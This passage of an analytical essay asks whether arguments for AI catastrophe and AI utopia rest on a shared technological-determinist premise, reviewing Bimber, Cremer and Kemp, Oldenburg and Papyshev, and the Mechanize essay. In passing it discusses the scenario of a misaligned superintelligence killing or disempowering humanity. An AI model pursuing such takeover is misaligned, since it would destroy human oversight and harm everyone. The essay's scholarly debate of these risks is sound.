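# Whether arguments for AI catastrophe and AI utopia rest on a shared determinist premise

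## What technological determinism claims, and how it could enter arguments about AI

Technological determinism is a family of views that stress how far technology develops by its own logic and how far it shapes society. Karl Marx wrote the best-known statement of the idea in 1847, that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Scholars still disagree about how literally he meant it. The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx collected thirteen essays on determinism in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). By then, historians who had looked closely at where technologies come from mostly took the opposite view, that technologies are social products and democracies can control them.

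Critics have since applied the term to two kinds of argument about AI. Some people argue that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity (a catastrophe argument). Others argue that it will probably bring lasting abundance, health and freedom from toil (a utopia argument). The critics, many of them from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people make and use science and technology, say that both camps mistakenly treat the growth of AI capability as something no society can choose to stop or redirect. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of rival AI narratives, describes the technology's course in each narrative as "predetermined". *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), on information retrieval (the research behind search engines), extends the complaint to computing in general, where it finds a dominant worldview that presupposes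 an AI future.

Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on what "determinism" means in it.

### Mild and extreme versions

The political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in 2015 that people mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss a claim, and that hardly anyone applies it to their own views. Dafoe suggested a more useful reading, on which a claim is determinist to the degree that it emphasises that technology changes autonomously and that it shapes society. Someone can accept either component without the other. They could think that the telephone would have arrived under any government, but that each country then used it as it liked. Or they could think that nuclear weapons exist only because a few governments decided to pay for them, but that once the weapons existed they rearranged world politics whatever anyone wanted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026),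 a critique of AI-risk scenarios, cites Dafoe for the strong form, which combines the most extreme versions of both components: technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change.

Smith and Marx drew a related distinction in their introduction, between hard and soft determinism. Hard determinism holds that the power to change society lies in the technology itself and that human choice has no real influence. Soft determinism treats technology as one force among economic, political and cultural ones, and holds that strong pressures narrow people's choices without removing them. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes a version in which hard determinism makes technology "the sufficient or necessary condition" of social change, while soft determinism makes it a key factor that may help change along. Necessity and sufficiency are very different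 claims. Almost everyone would grant that railways were necessary for the Victorian commuter suburb, but it is contentious to say that they were sufficient, so that the suburbs had to follow once the tracks were laid.

Paragas and Lin treat the positions as points on a continuum, with social determinism at the far end. The historian Thomas Hughes proposed that the right point changes as a technical system matures. He argued that society shapes young systems, but that mature ones, with money and habit behind them, increasingly shape society. He called this technological momentum.

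How many people stand at the hard end? Very few, if the political scientist Bruce Bimber is right. In his essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* he took the word "determinism" at its face value and asked which of the accounts that go by the name deserve it. He found three in circulation:

- On the normative account, a society comes to judge everything by efficiency, and technical standards crowd out moral and political ones.
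- On the unintended-consequences account, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw and nobody controls.
- On the nomological account (from the Greek for "law"), law-like relations connect technical causes to social effects, so that a given state of technology allows only one social future.

Bimber set two conditions for technological determinism: technology itself must be the cause, and it must make the outcome inevitable. The normative account fails because it attributes the outcome to people's norms, which people can change. The unintended consequences account fails because an effect that nobody foresaw may still have been preventable. Only the nomological account meets both conditions, and Bimber thought that a theory of history that met them would be implausible. He advised dropping the word "determinism" from debates about technology's social effects.

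By Bimber's standard, almost nobody who writes about AI is a technological determinist, which makes the critics' charge false nearly by definition. But most critics mean something milder, so that isn't enough to dismiss the charge. In a footnote, *Why do we need social singularity?* also gives the term a methodological sense, as a way of building scenarios that gives technical momentum more weight than institutions and interests. A writer can build scenarios this way without believing in any law of history. The fault would then be an omission, and a critic could show that it matters by adding the missing institutions to the scenario and checking whether it ends differently.

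Belief in technological determinism can have effects even if determinism is false. Rosalind Williams, another contributor to the 1994 collection, traced the belief to Turgot and Condorcet, French Enlightenment writers who expected civilisation to advance in step with science and technology. She concluded that "not machines but people create technological determinism". The belief can also be self-fulfilling. If enough legislators think a bill is pointless because the technology is coming anyway, the bill fails, and the technology comes partly because they thought it would.

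### Three claims under one name

Sorting determinist claims by what they assert is more helpful for arguments about AI than placing them on the hard-to-soft scale. People who call a technology "inevitable" may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The **autonomy claim** is that a technology will be developed whatever societies choose. *Prophets of Inevitability*, an MIT Technology Review essay on how journalists write about new devices, gives an everyday example. Ann Marsh, reporting for Forbes on tracking technology, worried that it might bring on Orwell's *1984*. She concluded that "the damned thing is practically here" and that the chips should fall where they may, rather than calling for legislation. According to the essay, historians and sociologists now consider such talk "laughable", but their opinion doesn't settle whether the claim is false.

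Another common reply is that demand drives invention. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological determinism* gives the example of companies developing drugs because people want treatments. This is true, but it does little to weaken the autonomy claim. If people everywhere want a treatment and will go on wanting it, their demand makes the drug more certain to arrive. Better evidence against the claim would be a society that could have had a technology, decided to do without it, and succeeded.

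The **impact claim** is that once a technology exists, its main social results follow from the technology itself. In a passage reprinted by The New Atlantis, Leo Marx gives the example of the common claim that the cotton-picking machine "set off the Great Migration" of Black farm workers from the American South to northern cities. Marx objected that such claims attribute to a machine the power to start events, and so draw attention away from the economic and political relations between people that produced the upheaval. Brey (2005) describes a similar dispute about the contraceptive pill. Realists hold that the pill has liberating powers of its own, while social constructivists hold that it has none and became a force for change because people gave it meanings and built practices around it.

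Grammar alone is weak evidence that a speaker holds the impact claim, though Marx was right that it is seductive. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a 2025 video lecture by the US senator Bernie Sanders titled "AI could wipe out the working class". That title has the same form as the cotton-picker sentence, but so does "smoking kills", which people do not take to mean that smokers cannot quit.

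A **forecast of choice** is a prediction that people could stop or redirect a technology but probably will not. An example is "The town could ban petrol leaf blowers, but the council will never get round to it." The speaker may be as gloomy and certain as Marsh, but accepts that a ban would work, contrary to the autonomy claim. The evidence for this forecast concerns councillors, residents and the price of electric blowers, not whether leaf blowers have an internal logic of development.

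A forecast of what people will choose is not an autonomy claim, however confident the forecaster is. A father may be certain that his daughter will order chocolate ice cream, because she always does, but she is still free to order lemon. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because people use words like "inevitable" and "necessary" both for what nobody can prevent and for what they are sure nobody will prevent.

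Causal determinism, the thesis philosophers discuss in debates about free will, is a different claim. It holds that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, prior causes fix every ban, treaty and budget vote as well as every invention, so technology has no special place among them. A government's decision could still end a research programme, in the sense that the programme would have continued if the government had decided otherwise. The autonomy claim would then be false even though causal determinism was true. Conversely, the autonomy claim could be true and causal determinism false, if the world contained real chance but some inventions would arrive however chance events turned out and whatever anyone decided.

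The autonomy claim, as defined here, concerns societies, including societies acting together. When an AI company says "if we stop, others will carry on", it is describing the limits of what one company can do, which is a weaker claim. All the companies and governments together might still be able to stop. Military and economic competition, which Dafoe uses to explain determinist patterns, operates in this gap between what each can do alone and what all could do together.

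The other complication is that "could, but won't" becomes harder to distinguish from "couldn't" as refusing a technology gets more difficult. A ban that required every country to inspect every data centre is possible in some sense, but a critic and a forecaster may well disagree about whether to count it as an option. No definition settles all such cases. The practical question is whether identifiable actors could do something that would make the technology much less likely.

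### The two arguments, premise by premise

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the catastrophe argument to two premises: AI systems will continue to improve until they become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It helps to add a premise that such AI is possible and to specify that the AI in question is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

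The catastrophe argument then runs:

1. It is possible to build superintelligence.
2. Someone will build it.
3. If someone builds it, it will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity.
4. So advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity.

And the utopia argument:

1. It is possible to build superintelligence.
2. Someone will build it.
3. If someone builds it, it will probably bring lasting abundance, health and freedom from toil.
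4. So advanced AI will probably bring lasting abundance, health and freedom from toil.

(Some optimists expect all this from AI well short of superintelligence. The form of the argument stays the same.)

The premise that superintelligence is possible contains no determinism of any kind. Plenty of things are possible that nobody will ever build.

The premise that someone will build it is where the autonomy claim could enter, and it could enter both arguments in the same words. But the premise gives no reason for itself. "Someone will build it, because nothing any society does can prevent it" rests on the autonomy claim. "Someone will build it, because the profits are enormous and governments are slow" rests on a forecast of choice. A reader who sees only the bare premise can't tell which of these the writer believes, and I suspect—

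though it would be hard to prove—that much of the quarrel between the two camps and their critics starts there.

The impact claim fits most naturally in the conditional premise. In the catastrophe argument, it would be the claim that any superintelligence people could build would end in disaster, whoever built it and under whatever rules. A forecast of choice can also support this premise, for example that safe designs exist but developers in a hurry will not use them. Leo Marx's complaint about machines as the subjects of active verbs has less force here than it had against claims about the cotton picker, because a cotton picker has no goals, while the catastrophe argument concerns a machine that would pursue its own. Whether such a machine is likely is open to argument, and rewording the sentence cannot settle it.

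In the utopia argument, the conditional premise has to connect the technology to a different outcome, abundance and freedom from toil. In *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, Swer (2023) divides technological determinism into optimistic and critical forms. The optimistic form holds that technology shapes, or at least facilitates, changes for the better. Facilitating is too weak for the utopia argument, which needs abundance to be probable. A machine could multiply an economy's output without changing who owns what, and whether more output frees people from toil depends on wages, taxes and property law. The optimist can say that these will adjust by themselves once the output exists, which is the impact claim, or can predict that voters and governments will adjust them, which is a forecast of choice.

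### Putting numbers on it

Both arguments have the same arithmetic:

P(outcome) = P(built) × P(outcome | built)

P(built) is the probability that someone builds superintelligence, and P(outcome | built) is the probability of the outcome given that someone does. The full formula also has a term for reaching the outcome without superintelligence. That term is zero for a catastrophe that superintelligence causes. It need not be zero for abundance, since people might get rich and healthy in other ways, but the utopia argument concerns abundance that AI brings.

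*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a more elaborate split, dividing the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components. It describes its figures as rough guesses, "vaguely linked" to what experts have said. Longer chains can overstate the calculated risk by leaving out a way to survive, whereas a split into "built" and "not built" covers every case.

In an invented example, a pessimist puts P(built) at 0.95 and the probability of catastrophe given building at 0.9. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If P(built) falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the overall probability falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Catastrophe goes from likely to unlikely, although the pessimist has not changed their mind about what superintelligence would do.

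An optimist who assigns a probability of 0.9 to abundance if the technology is built gets the same totals as the pessimist: 0.855 when P(built) is 0.95, and 0.27 when it falls to 0.3. One person couldn't consistently assign 0.9 to both abundance and catastrophe if each excludes the other, but two people could agree completely on P(built) and disagree only about what comes after. The pessimist would then welcome the fall in P(built), while the optimist would regret it.

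Holding the 0.9 fixed is a simplification, because whatever lowers P(built) may also change the conditional probability. If a treaty also gave researchers time to make the systems safer, and the pessimist's 0.9 dropped to 0.5 as a result, the total would be 0.15. If the treaty drove the work into secret and careless laboratories, the 0.9 might rise.

The figure of 0.95 is also compatible with both the autonomy claim and a forecast of choice. One person may think the probability is 0.95 whether or not governments try to stop the technology. Another may think that building is certain if governments carry on, that it has a probability of 0.3 if they make a serious effort to stop it, and that the chance of their carrying on is 0.93. That gives 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.951, which is practically the same. The first person would consider a campaign for a treaty a waste of time, while the second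 would consider it unlikely to succeed but very valuable if it did, since success would lower P(built) to 0.3.

### Removing the autonomy claim

We can test whether an argument depends on determinism or merely sounds determinist by dropping the autonomy claim. This means granting that societies could stop or redirect the technology, then checking what support remains for the premise that someone will build it. If none remains, the argument supports only a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built it. If the writer has given reasons to expect that people will go ahead anyway, the conclusion stands with whatever probability those reasons support. If the conclusion was conditional from the start, removing the autonomy claim does not affect it.

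Some writing about AI catastrophe does not assume that technology develops independently of human choice. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post about a philosophy paper on existential risk ("xrisk"), reconstructs the argument from the premises that superintelligence "is possible and would be out of human control" and that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. These premises don't imply that anyone will build such a system, and the argument concludes only that one is possible and might have a goal at odds with human existence. Critch (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, catalogues ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and hopes to make them impossible by supporting humanity's "collective ability to avoid them on purpose", which assumes that human choices can affect the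 outcome.

The two-premise argument in *AI Survival Stories* is harder to classify. Its first premise, that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, is compatible with both the autonomy claim and a forecast about what people will choose, so the result of the test depends on a writer's reasons for the premise. A writer who relies on the forecast needs evidence about companies, voters and governments, which technical trends alone can't provide.

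The impact claim requires a separate test, which is to ask whether the outcome would change if different people built the same technology under different rules.

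## The charge that both sides assume AI's course is fixed

Critics who call both AI optimists and pessimists determinist seldom specify what they mean. Some mean that both camps think nobody can stop AI. Others mean that both expect the technology alone to determine what happens next, and a few mean only that both want the same future. The critics are most persuasive when they identify a belief the two camps must share before they can disagree about anything else.

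### A belief that comes before hope and fear

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask why so many people expect advanced AI to transform society at all, and set aside whether it would be good or bad. The first question logically comes before the second, but public debate tends to skip it. Their example is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. He did not mention the experts who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks) is coming, or that it would change much.

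Fisher and Severini call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Transformationalists include both people who expect AI to eliminate disease and people who expect it to eliminate humanity. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-run technology forecasts but disagree with transformationalists about the rate or the model. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are worthless or should at least be replaced by shorter-term ones.

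The critics' best evidence comes from the strong transformationalists, whose statements, taken at face value, are claims that technology develops autonomously. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that a coming "singularity", after which machines would have transformed human life beyond recognition, was more certain than the technical route to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later derived the same event from a law of accelerating returns that he traced back to the Big Bang. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a future that was both great and "unstoppable".

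Even arguments that seem to treat AI's course as fixed include predictions about what people will choose. When Vinge restated his case in 1993, he added human motives as a third mechanism, alongside accelerating progress and self-improving machines. He predicted that people would stop at nothing to be first because the winner stood to gain so much. Fisher and Severini find a similar mixture in the arguments of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, costs and the incentives of chief executives.

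The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the critics' main example of the weak variant. In 2009 he named two conditions for a "posthuman" future, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both likely but neither certain. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century and that superintelligence might follow soon after.

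Fisher and Severini think the surveys reintroduced the older belief that the singularity was coming. Ideas like Vinge's were widespread among AI researchers at the time. Bostrom and his co-author on the surveys acknowledged that people who agree to answer questions about the date of AGI probably already think AGI is worth discussing. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the response rate in the more recent survey was only 31%. If many respondents had absorbed the belief in a coming singularity, averaging their answers turned that belief into a respectable-looking probability.

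This is a good reason not to treat the surveys as independent confirmation. If fifty people have read the same book, their agreement adds little to what was already in it. But Fisher and Severini infer the influence from how common the ideas were, and they have no data on why any respondent gave a particular date. The bias also wouldn't make Bostrom's estimate determinist. Even if his date were decades too early, he could still think that governments were able to prevent what he predicted. We can't tell from an average date whether the respondents thought that nobody could stop the research or only that nobody would.

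The rest of their analysis has the same gap. To expect AGI soon, they argue, a transformationalist has to defend three positions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle: that intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, that history over very long periods is a fair guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Neither the catastrophe nor the utopia argument needs exponential improvement, because steady progress would reach the same point later. None of the three concerns whether a society could decide to stop developing AI.

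For that reason a skeptic can be as determinist as a transformationalist. The forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for years that Kurzweil mistakes the steep middle of an S-curve, which eventually flattens, for endless exponential growth. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, a figure he offered as notional. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at around 92% and still rising. Modis expects less of technology than Kurzweil does, but his natural growth curve leaves no more room for political decisions to change the outcome than Kurzweil's exponential one.

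### How a forecast becomes a fixed point

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describe how the assumption enters policy. Someone assigns AGI a probability, the discussion soon takes its arrival for granted, and every other policy has to fit around it. They argue that AGI should instead be treated as one possible outcome among others, which governments may promote or avoid. Once people treat it as destiny, they stop asking what AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to align the superintelligence they expect.

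This could happen even if nobody involved believed the autonomy claim. A ministry might plan for AGI within ten years simply because its advisers think that's likely. After a few more reports, its officials may have forgotten that the advisers' estimate depended partly on a guess about what the ministry would do.

Loi and colleagues do attribute the autonomy claim to both camps, however, and their examples don't support this. They quote Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, which concerns know-how. They quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt". That sentence doesn't imply that people can't halt them. They also cite, as determinism in a more pessimistic tone, a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the catastrophe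 argument, titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky would have no reason to ask for a shutdown if he thought AI would come whatever anyone did.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) looks for the explanation in the forecasters' interests. He observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence, including Altman and Elon Musk, are the people building it, and he calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". He argues that the warnings cast the builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment and very little regulation, while the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates drops out of the discussion. O'Sullivan also attributes the autonomy claim to the forecasters, since on his account the guardians are indispensable only because superintelligence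 is coming regardless.

A forecaster's interests are a good reason to check a forecast, but they don't make it false. O'Sullivan's explanation also covers only some of the pessimists. It fits an executive who warns of disaster while raising money to build AI, but it is a poor fit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a research organisation, wants governments to be able to halt AI development altogether, which would not bring any AI company light regulation.

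The linguist Emily Bender regards claims that AI is inevitable as part of a sales pitch. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term "AI" lumps together systems with little in common, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or produce text. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call this a con in *The AI Con* (2025). In her account, fluent text creates the illusion of a thinking machine, and the shared label extends that illusion to unrelated products. If "AI" does not name a single technology, it has no single course that could be inevitable.

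Bender directs the autonomy charge mainly at companies and at governments that race one another, but she finds the same assumption in well-meant policy. She says people who worry about a "digital divide" and want every nation to reach the AI future together presuppose that every nation should be heading there, which she calls a colonialist viewpoint. She also holds that no existing system comes close to what its sellers promise. A reader who disagrees with her about what the technology can do can still agree that calling it "inevitable" helps sell it. The AI Now Institute also criticizes narratives that make AI's current path appear inevitable, though it grants that the path is hard to contest.

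In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) addresses the impact claim. boyd defines determinism as "if x, then y", meaning that if we do something, a particular outcome is inevitable. By this definition, saying that social media will connect the world is as determinist as saying that it will destroy democracy. The definition leaves open whether anyone has to build x. boyd finds determinism among technology's critics as well as its promoters, and recommends thinking in probabilities. A new bridge, for example, makes some futures for a city more likely and others less likely without determining which one happens.

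Much writing about AI catastrophe is not determinist by boyd's standard, because it concludes that disaster is probable and estimates how probable. The charge is harder to dismiss when a forecaster puts the probability at 99%, though even that forecaster may be overconfident rather than determinist.

### Shared ideals and shared assumptions

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces both camps to a common ancestry. Its title uses an acronym they coined for seven movements, running from transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings by technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In Bender's summary of their case, the movements share members and ideas, have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and rank people by a supposed general intelligence that AGI is meant to surpass. The Montreal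 AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper discusses AGI's utopia and apocalypse under the heading "Two sides of the same coin". Torres has also compared two present-day groups. Effective altruists try to do good by evidence and calculation, and many of them fear AI catastrophe. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. Torres has written that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical", a line quoted on the site of DAIR (the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded).

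Even if all of this is right, it isn't a charge of determinism, because two people can long for the same future and both think it might never come. Gebru and Torres attribute a shared ideal to the two camps, and none of the three claims follows from that. Ozy Brennan questions even the shared ideal in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calling the bundle a loosely connected group of beliefs and asking whether the label is informative.

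However, a shared ideal could produce something that looks like determinism, as Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in existential-risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They argue that its most influential authors treat dangers as the product of "inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress", and so rarely study the political and economic forces that create them. Stopping a dangerous technology is then no longer considered an option.

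Cremer and Kemp find several reasons in the literature for not trying to stop a technology. Some writers think technology cannot be stopped. Others think military and economic competition selects for any technology that gives a strong strategic advantage. Many effective altruists judge that attempts at control are too unlikely to succeed to be worth the effort. The first reason treats technology as autonomous, while the last is a forecast of what people will choose. Competition can support either view, depending on whether the rivals could agree to stop. For Cremer and Kemp the distinction makes little practical difference, since nobody works on a ban in any of these cases.

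Cremer and Kemp support the charge with the example of the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help, yet he recommends research into aligned AGI rather than moratoria or citizen surveys. The field usually proposes differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones without expecting to stop progress as a whole. Cremer and Kemp reasonably ask why it should be easier to fine-tune the order of many interlinked technologies across the world than to ban one of them, and anyone who rejects bans as unrealistic ought to have an answer.

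But the reasons differ in what would change a person's mind. Evidence of new political support for a ban would sway someone who thinks a ban is merely unlikely, but it would hardly sway someone who thinks technology is unstoppable.

Cremer and Kemp also raise the possibility that some authors don't want to stop. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Anyone who accepts that definition has a reason to fear a successful ban on advanced technology, which they would fear only if they thought it possible. In that case, these authors leave out the option of stopping because of their values.

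Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which Cremer and Kemp cite as evidence, lies somewhere in between. It holds that if technological development does not cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities. This means humanity could stop developing technology altogether, but could not permanently forgo one important capability while developing the rest, as most opponents of superintelligence would like to do. So the conjecture is an autonomy claim about each individual technology, though it sets no date.

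### Three manifestos compared

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, is the most direct attempt to show that rival camps share a determinist premise. They use the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of a desirable future that a group shares and builds into its institutions. They choose one manifesto-like text for each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for accelerationists, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for scholars who focus on AI's present harms. They read each text for its vision of the future, its social values, its view of science and technology, and the room it leaves for human agency.

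| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity | Growth and technology bring abundance | Communities shape technology and refuse harmful systems |
| Society and values | Survival comes first, and AI labs do not take the danger seriously enough | Builders and free markets drive progress, and regulators obstruct it | Marginalised people help lead research and receive pay for it |
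| Science and technology | AI takes over research and outpaces human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and leaving a system unbuilt can be right |
| Agency | Disaster follows unless governments can switch development off | Prosperity follows if markets stay free | Inequality deepens unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude from the last row that all three groups assume AI's future is "both inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt the group's own remedy. They say each text describes humanity as being at a critical juncture where everything depends on one radical intervention.

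Oldenburg and Papyshev use "determinism" to mean something different in each case. In MIRI's case they mean both the autonomy claim, that an arms race is driving development towards a point of no return, and the impact claim, that superintelligence would then disempower people. In Andreessen's case they mean chiefly the impact claim, a fixed relation between technology, free markets and human flourishing. In DAIR's case they mean that unequal societies will build technology that keeps them unequal. They rightly call this "societal" determinism, because society is the cause and technology the effect. DAIR's view therefore doesn't meet Bimber's first condition for technological determinism, which was that technology itself be the cause.

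### "Inevitable unless we act"

A warning that something will happen unless someone acts can be confident, but it makes sense only if the action would work. Nobody would say "The bath will overflow unless someone turns off the tap" if the tap couldn't be turned. MIRI's text, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, is a warning of this kind. They call it "explicitly fatalistic", but they also report that MIRI sees a narrow window for international action and wants states to build an off switch, which a fatalist would consider useless.

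Oldenburg and Papyshev say that Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle on a predetermined path to prosperity. But they also report that his manifesto names stagnation and regulatory overreach among its enemies, and if regulators can block the path, it isn't predetermined. Someone who believed the autonomy claim could ignore regulators. The impact claim is easier to find in his writing, for instance in his belief that more technology can solve every material problem.

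A warning that contains an "unless" can still be determinist. If the speaker considers the only exception impossible ("unless every government on Earth cooperates perfectly for ever"), the warning is still an autonomy claim. To tell the difference, a critic would have to ask how likely the speaker thinks the remedy is, and whether anything short of it would help.

DAIR rejects determinism, and Oldenburg and Papyshev report, under the heading of visions of the future, that it does not imagine AI as inevitable. Three headings later they find determinism in the same text because DAIR expects injustice to continue unless people organise against it. This suggests that their method counts a warning that harm will continue without action as determinism. By that test almost any reformer would be a determinist, including a campaigner for cycle lanes who says that cyclists will go on dying until the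 council acts.

It is also hard to find a case that the method would not label determinist. After the three manifestos, Oldenburg and Papyshev turn briefly to government policy and find determinist logic in the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They count the EU's AI Act because it sorts systems by risk in advance, and the 2023 US executive order because it treats the amount of computation used in training as a sign of danger (one threshold is 10²⁶ operations). Such rules may be crude, but the policymakers who write them are trying to influence how companies build AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that effective governance "requires explicitly rejecting deterministic narratives". This is much like the warnings they criticise, since it also says that policy will go wrong unless people adopt the proposed remedy.

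Part of the pattern may come from Oldenburg and Papyshev's choice of manifestos. People write manifestos to get others to act, so they tend to describe a bad or endangered future and an urgent remedy. Three manifestos on another subject would probably share that structure. One text per group is also a very small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev present theirs as a snapshot that doesn't capture the full range of positions. A more informative comparison would include forecasts and technical reports from each camp, and at least one writer who thinks nothing can be done. If the method gave the same result for that writer and MIRI, it would be measuring urgency rather than belief in a fixed course.

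### What a single drastic remedy leaves out

Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better argument, which still holds. A writer can grant that people have a choice but describe the options so narrowly that little choice remains. If the only alternatives are extinction and a worldwide halt, a legislator who thinks a halt is politically impossible will conclude that there is nothing to do. Similarly, any rule will seem to favor stagnation if the only alternative to stagnation is free markets. Writers who frame the choice in these ways haven't made the autonomy claim, but their readers may act as though it were true.

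The options overlooked when AI's course is assumed to be fixed are ordinary ones. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to keep public records of the harm AI systems do, give injured people a way to seek redress, and test policies in small pilots, then revise them based on the results. Their model is South Korea's response to Covid-19, in which the government acted quickly on testing and contact tracing and kept adjusting as the figures came in. Cremer and Kemp would add moratoria and transparency rules. They would also like more attention to exposure, meaning how far people put themselves in a position to be affected by a technology, which researchers neglect if they assume the technology will arrive regardless.

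The two pairs of critics, however, object to opposite omissions. Cremer and Kemp, who first circulated their paper in December 2021, objected that people who study existential risk had dismissed bans as unrealistic. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that MIRI, in 2025, offers hardly anything except a ban. By campaigning for a worldwide halt, MIRI has taken up the option whose absence Cremer and Kemp regarded as a sign of determinism. So narrowing the options is a separate fault, which a writer can commit with or without a determinist premise.

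Proposing only drastic measures isn't always a fault, since the proposer may have considered milder ones and found that they don't work. MIRI passes over milder measures because it believes a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that nuclear regulators revised their safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but concede that people who fear AI catastrophe often describe it as allowing no second attempt. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, so society can improve its oversight before the stakes become too high. They leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds.

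The critics and MIRI still disagree about the conditional premise of the catastrophe argument. If small failures come first and resemble the large one, then incident records, pilots and redress could prevent a catastrophe, and a writer who omits them leaves out something important. If the first serious failure is one that no one can recover from, those measures may still greatly help people harmed by present systems, but they would not remove the danger that worries MIRI.

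## Optimist arguments, from a fixed future to a conditional one

Most of the pessimists whom critics call determinist want governments to stop something, so the charge is hard to sustain. It fits some optimists better. In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, made the autonomy claim outright in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. They reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain and compare it to a stream running into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor.

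### The Mechanize essay, step by step

The argument runs:

1. Every invention depends on earlier inventions.
2. Inventions appear soon after they become possible.
3. Attempts to do without a technology fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
4. Full automation, in which machines do every job without human help, offers such an advantage, so it will come.
5. Full automation is desirable, so people should hasten it.

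Hardly anyone would dispute that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. This dependence limits the order in which inventions can appear, but it gives no reason to think that any particular one will appear.

Barnett and colleagues support the claim that inventions arrive promptly mostly with cases of multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same invention at about the same time. They also give an example from AI, estimating from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But examples like these mostly involve inventions that people wanted and nobody was trying to prevent. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for instance, separately worked out how to smelt aluminium in 1886, when no government had banned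 it. Their success suggests that the loss of either inventor would have made little difference, but it is much weaker evidence of what a ban on the whole line of work would have done.

The step about failed limits introduces the autonomy claim. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The one exception they admit is human cloning, but they reply that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a real advantage, and that people have held back from it for only about a generation.

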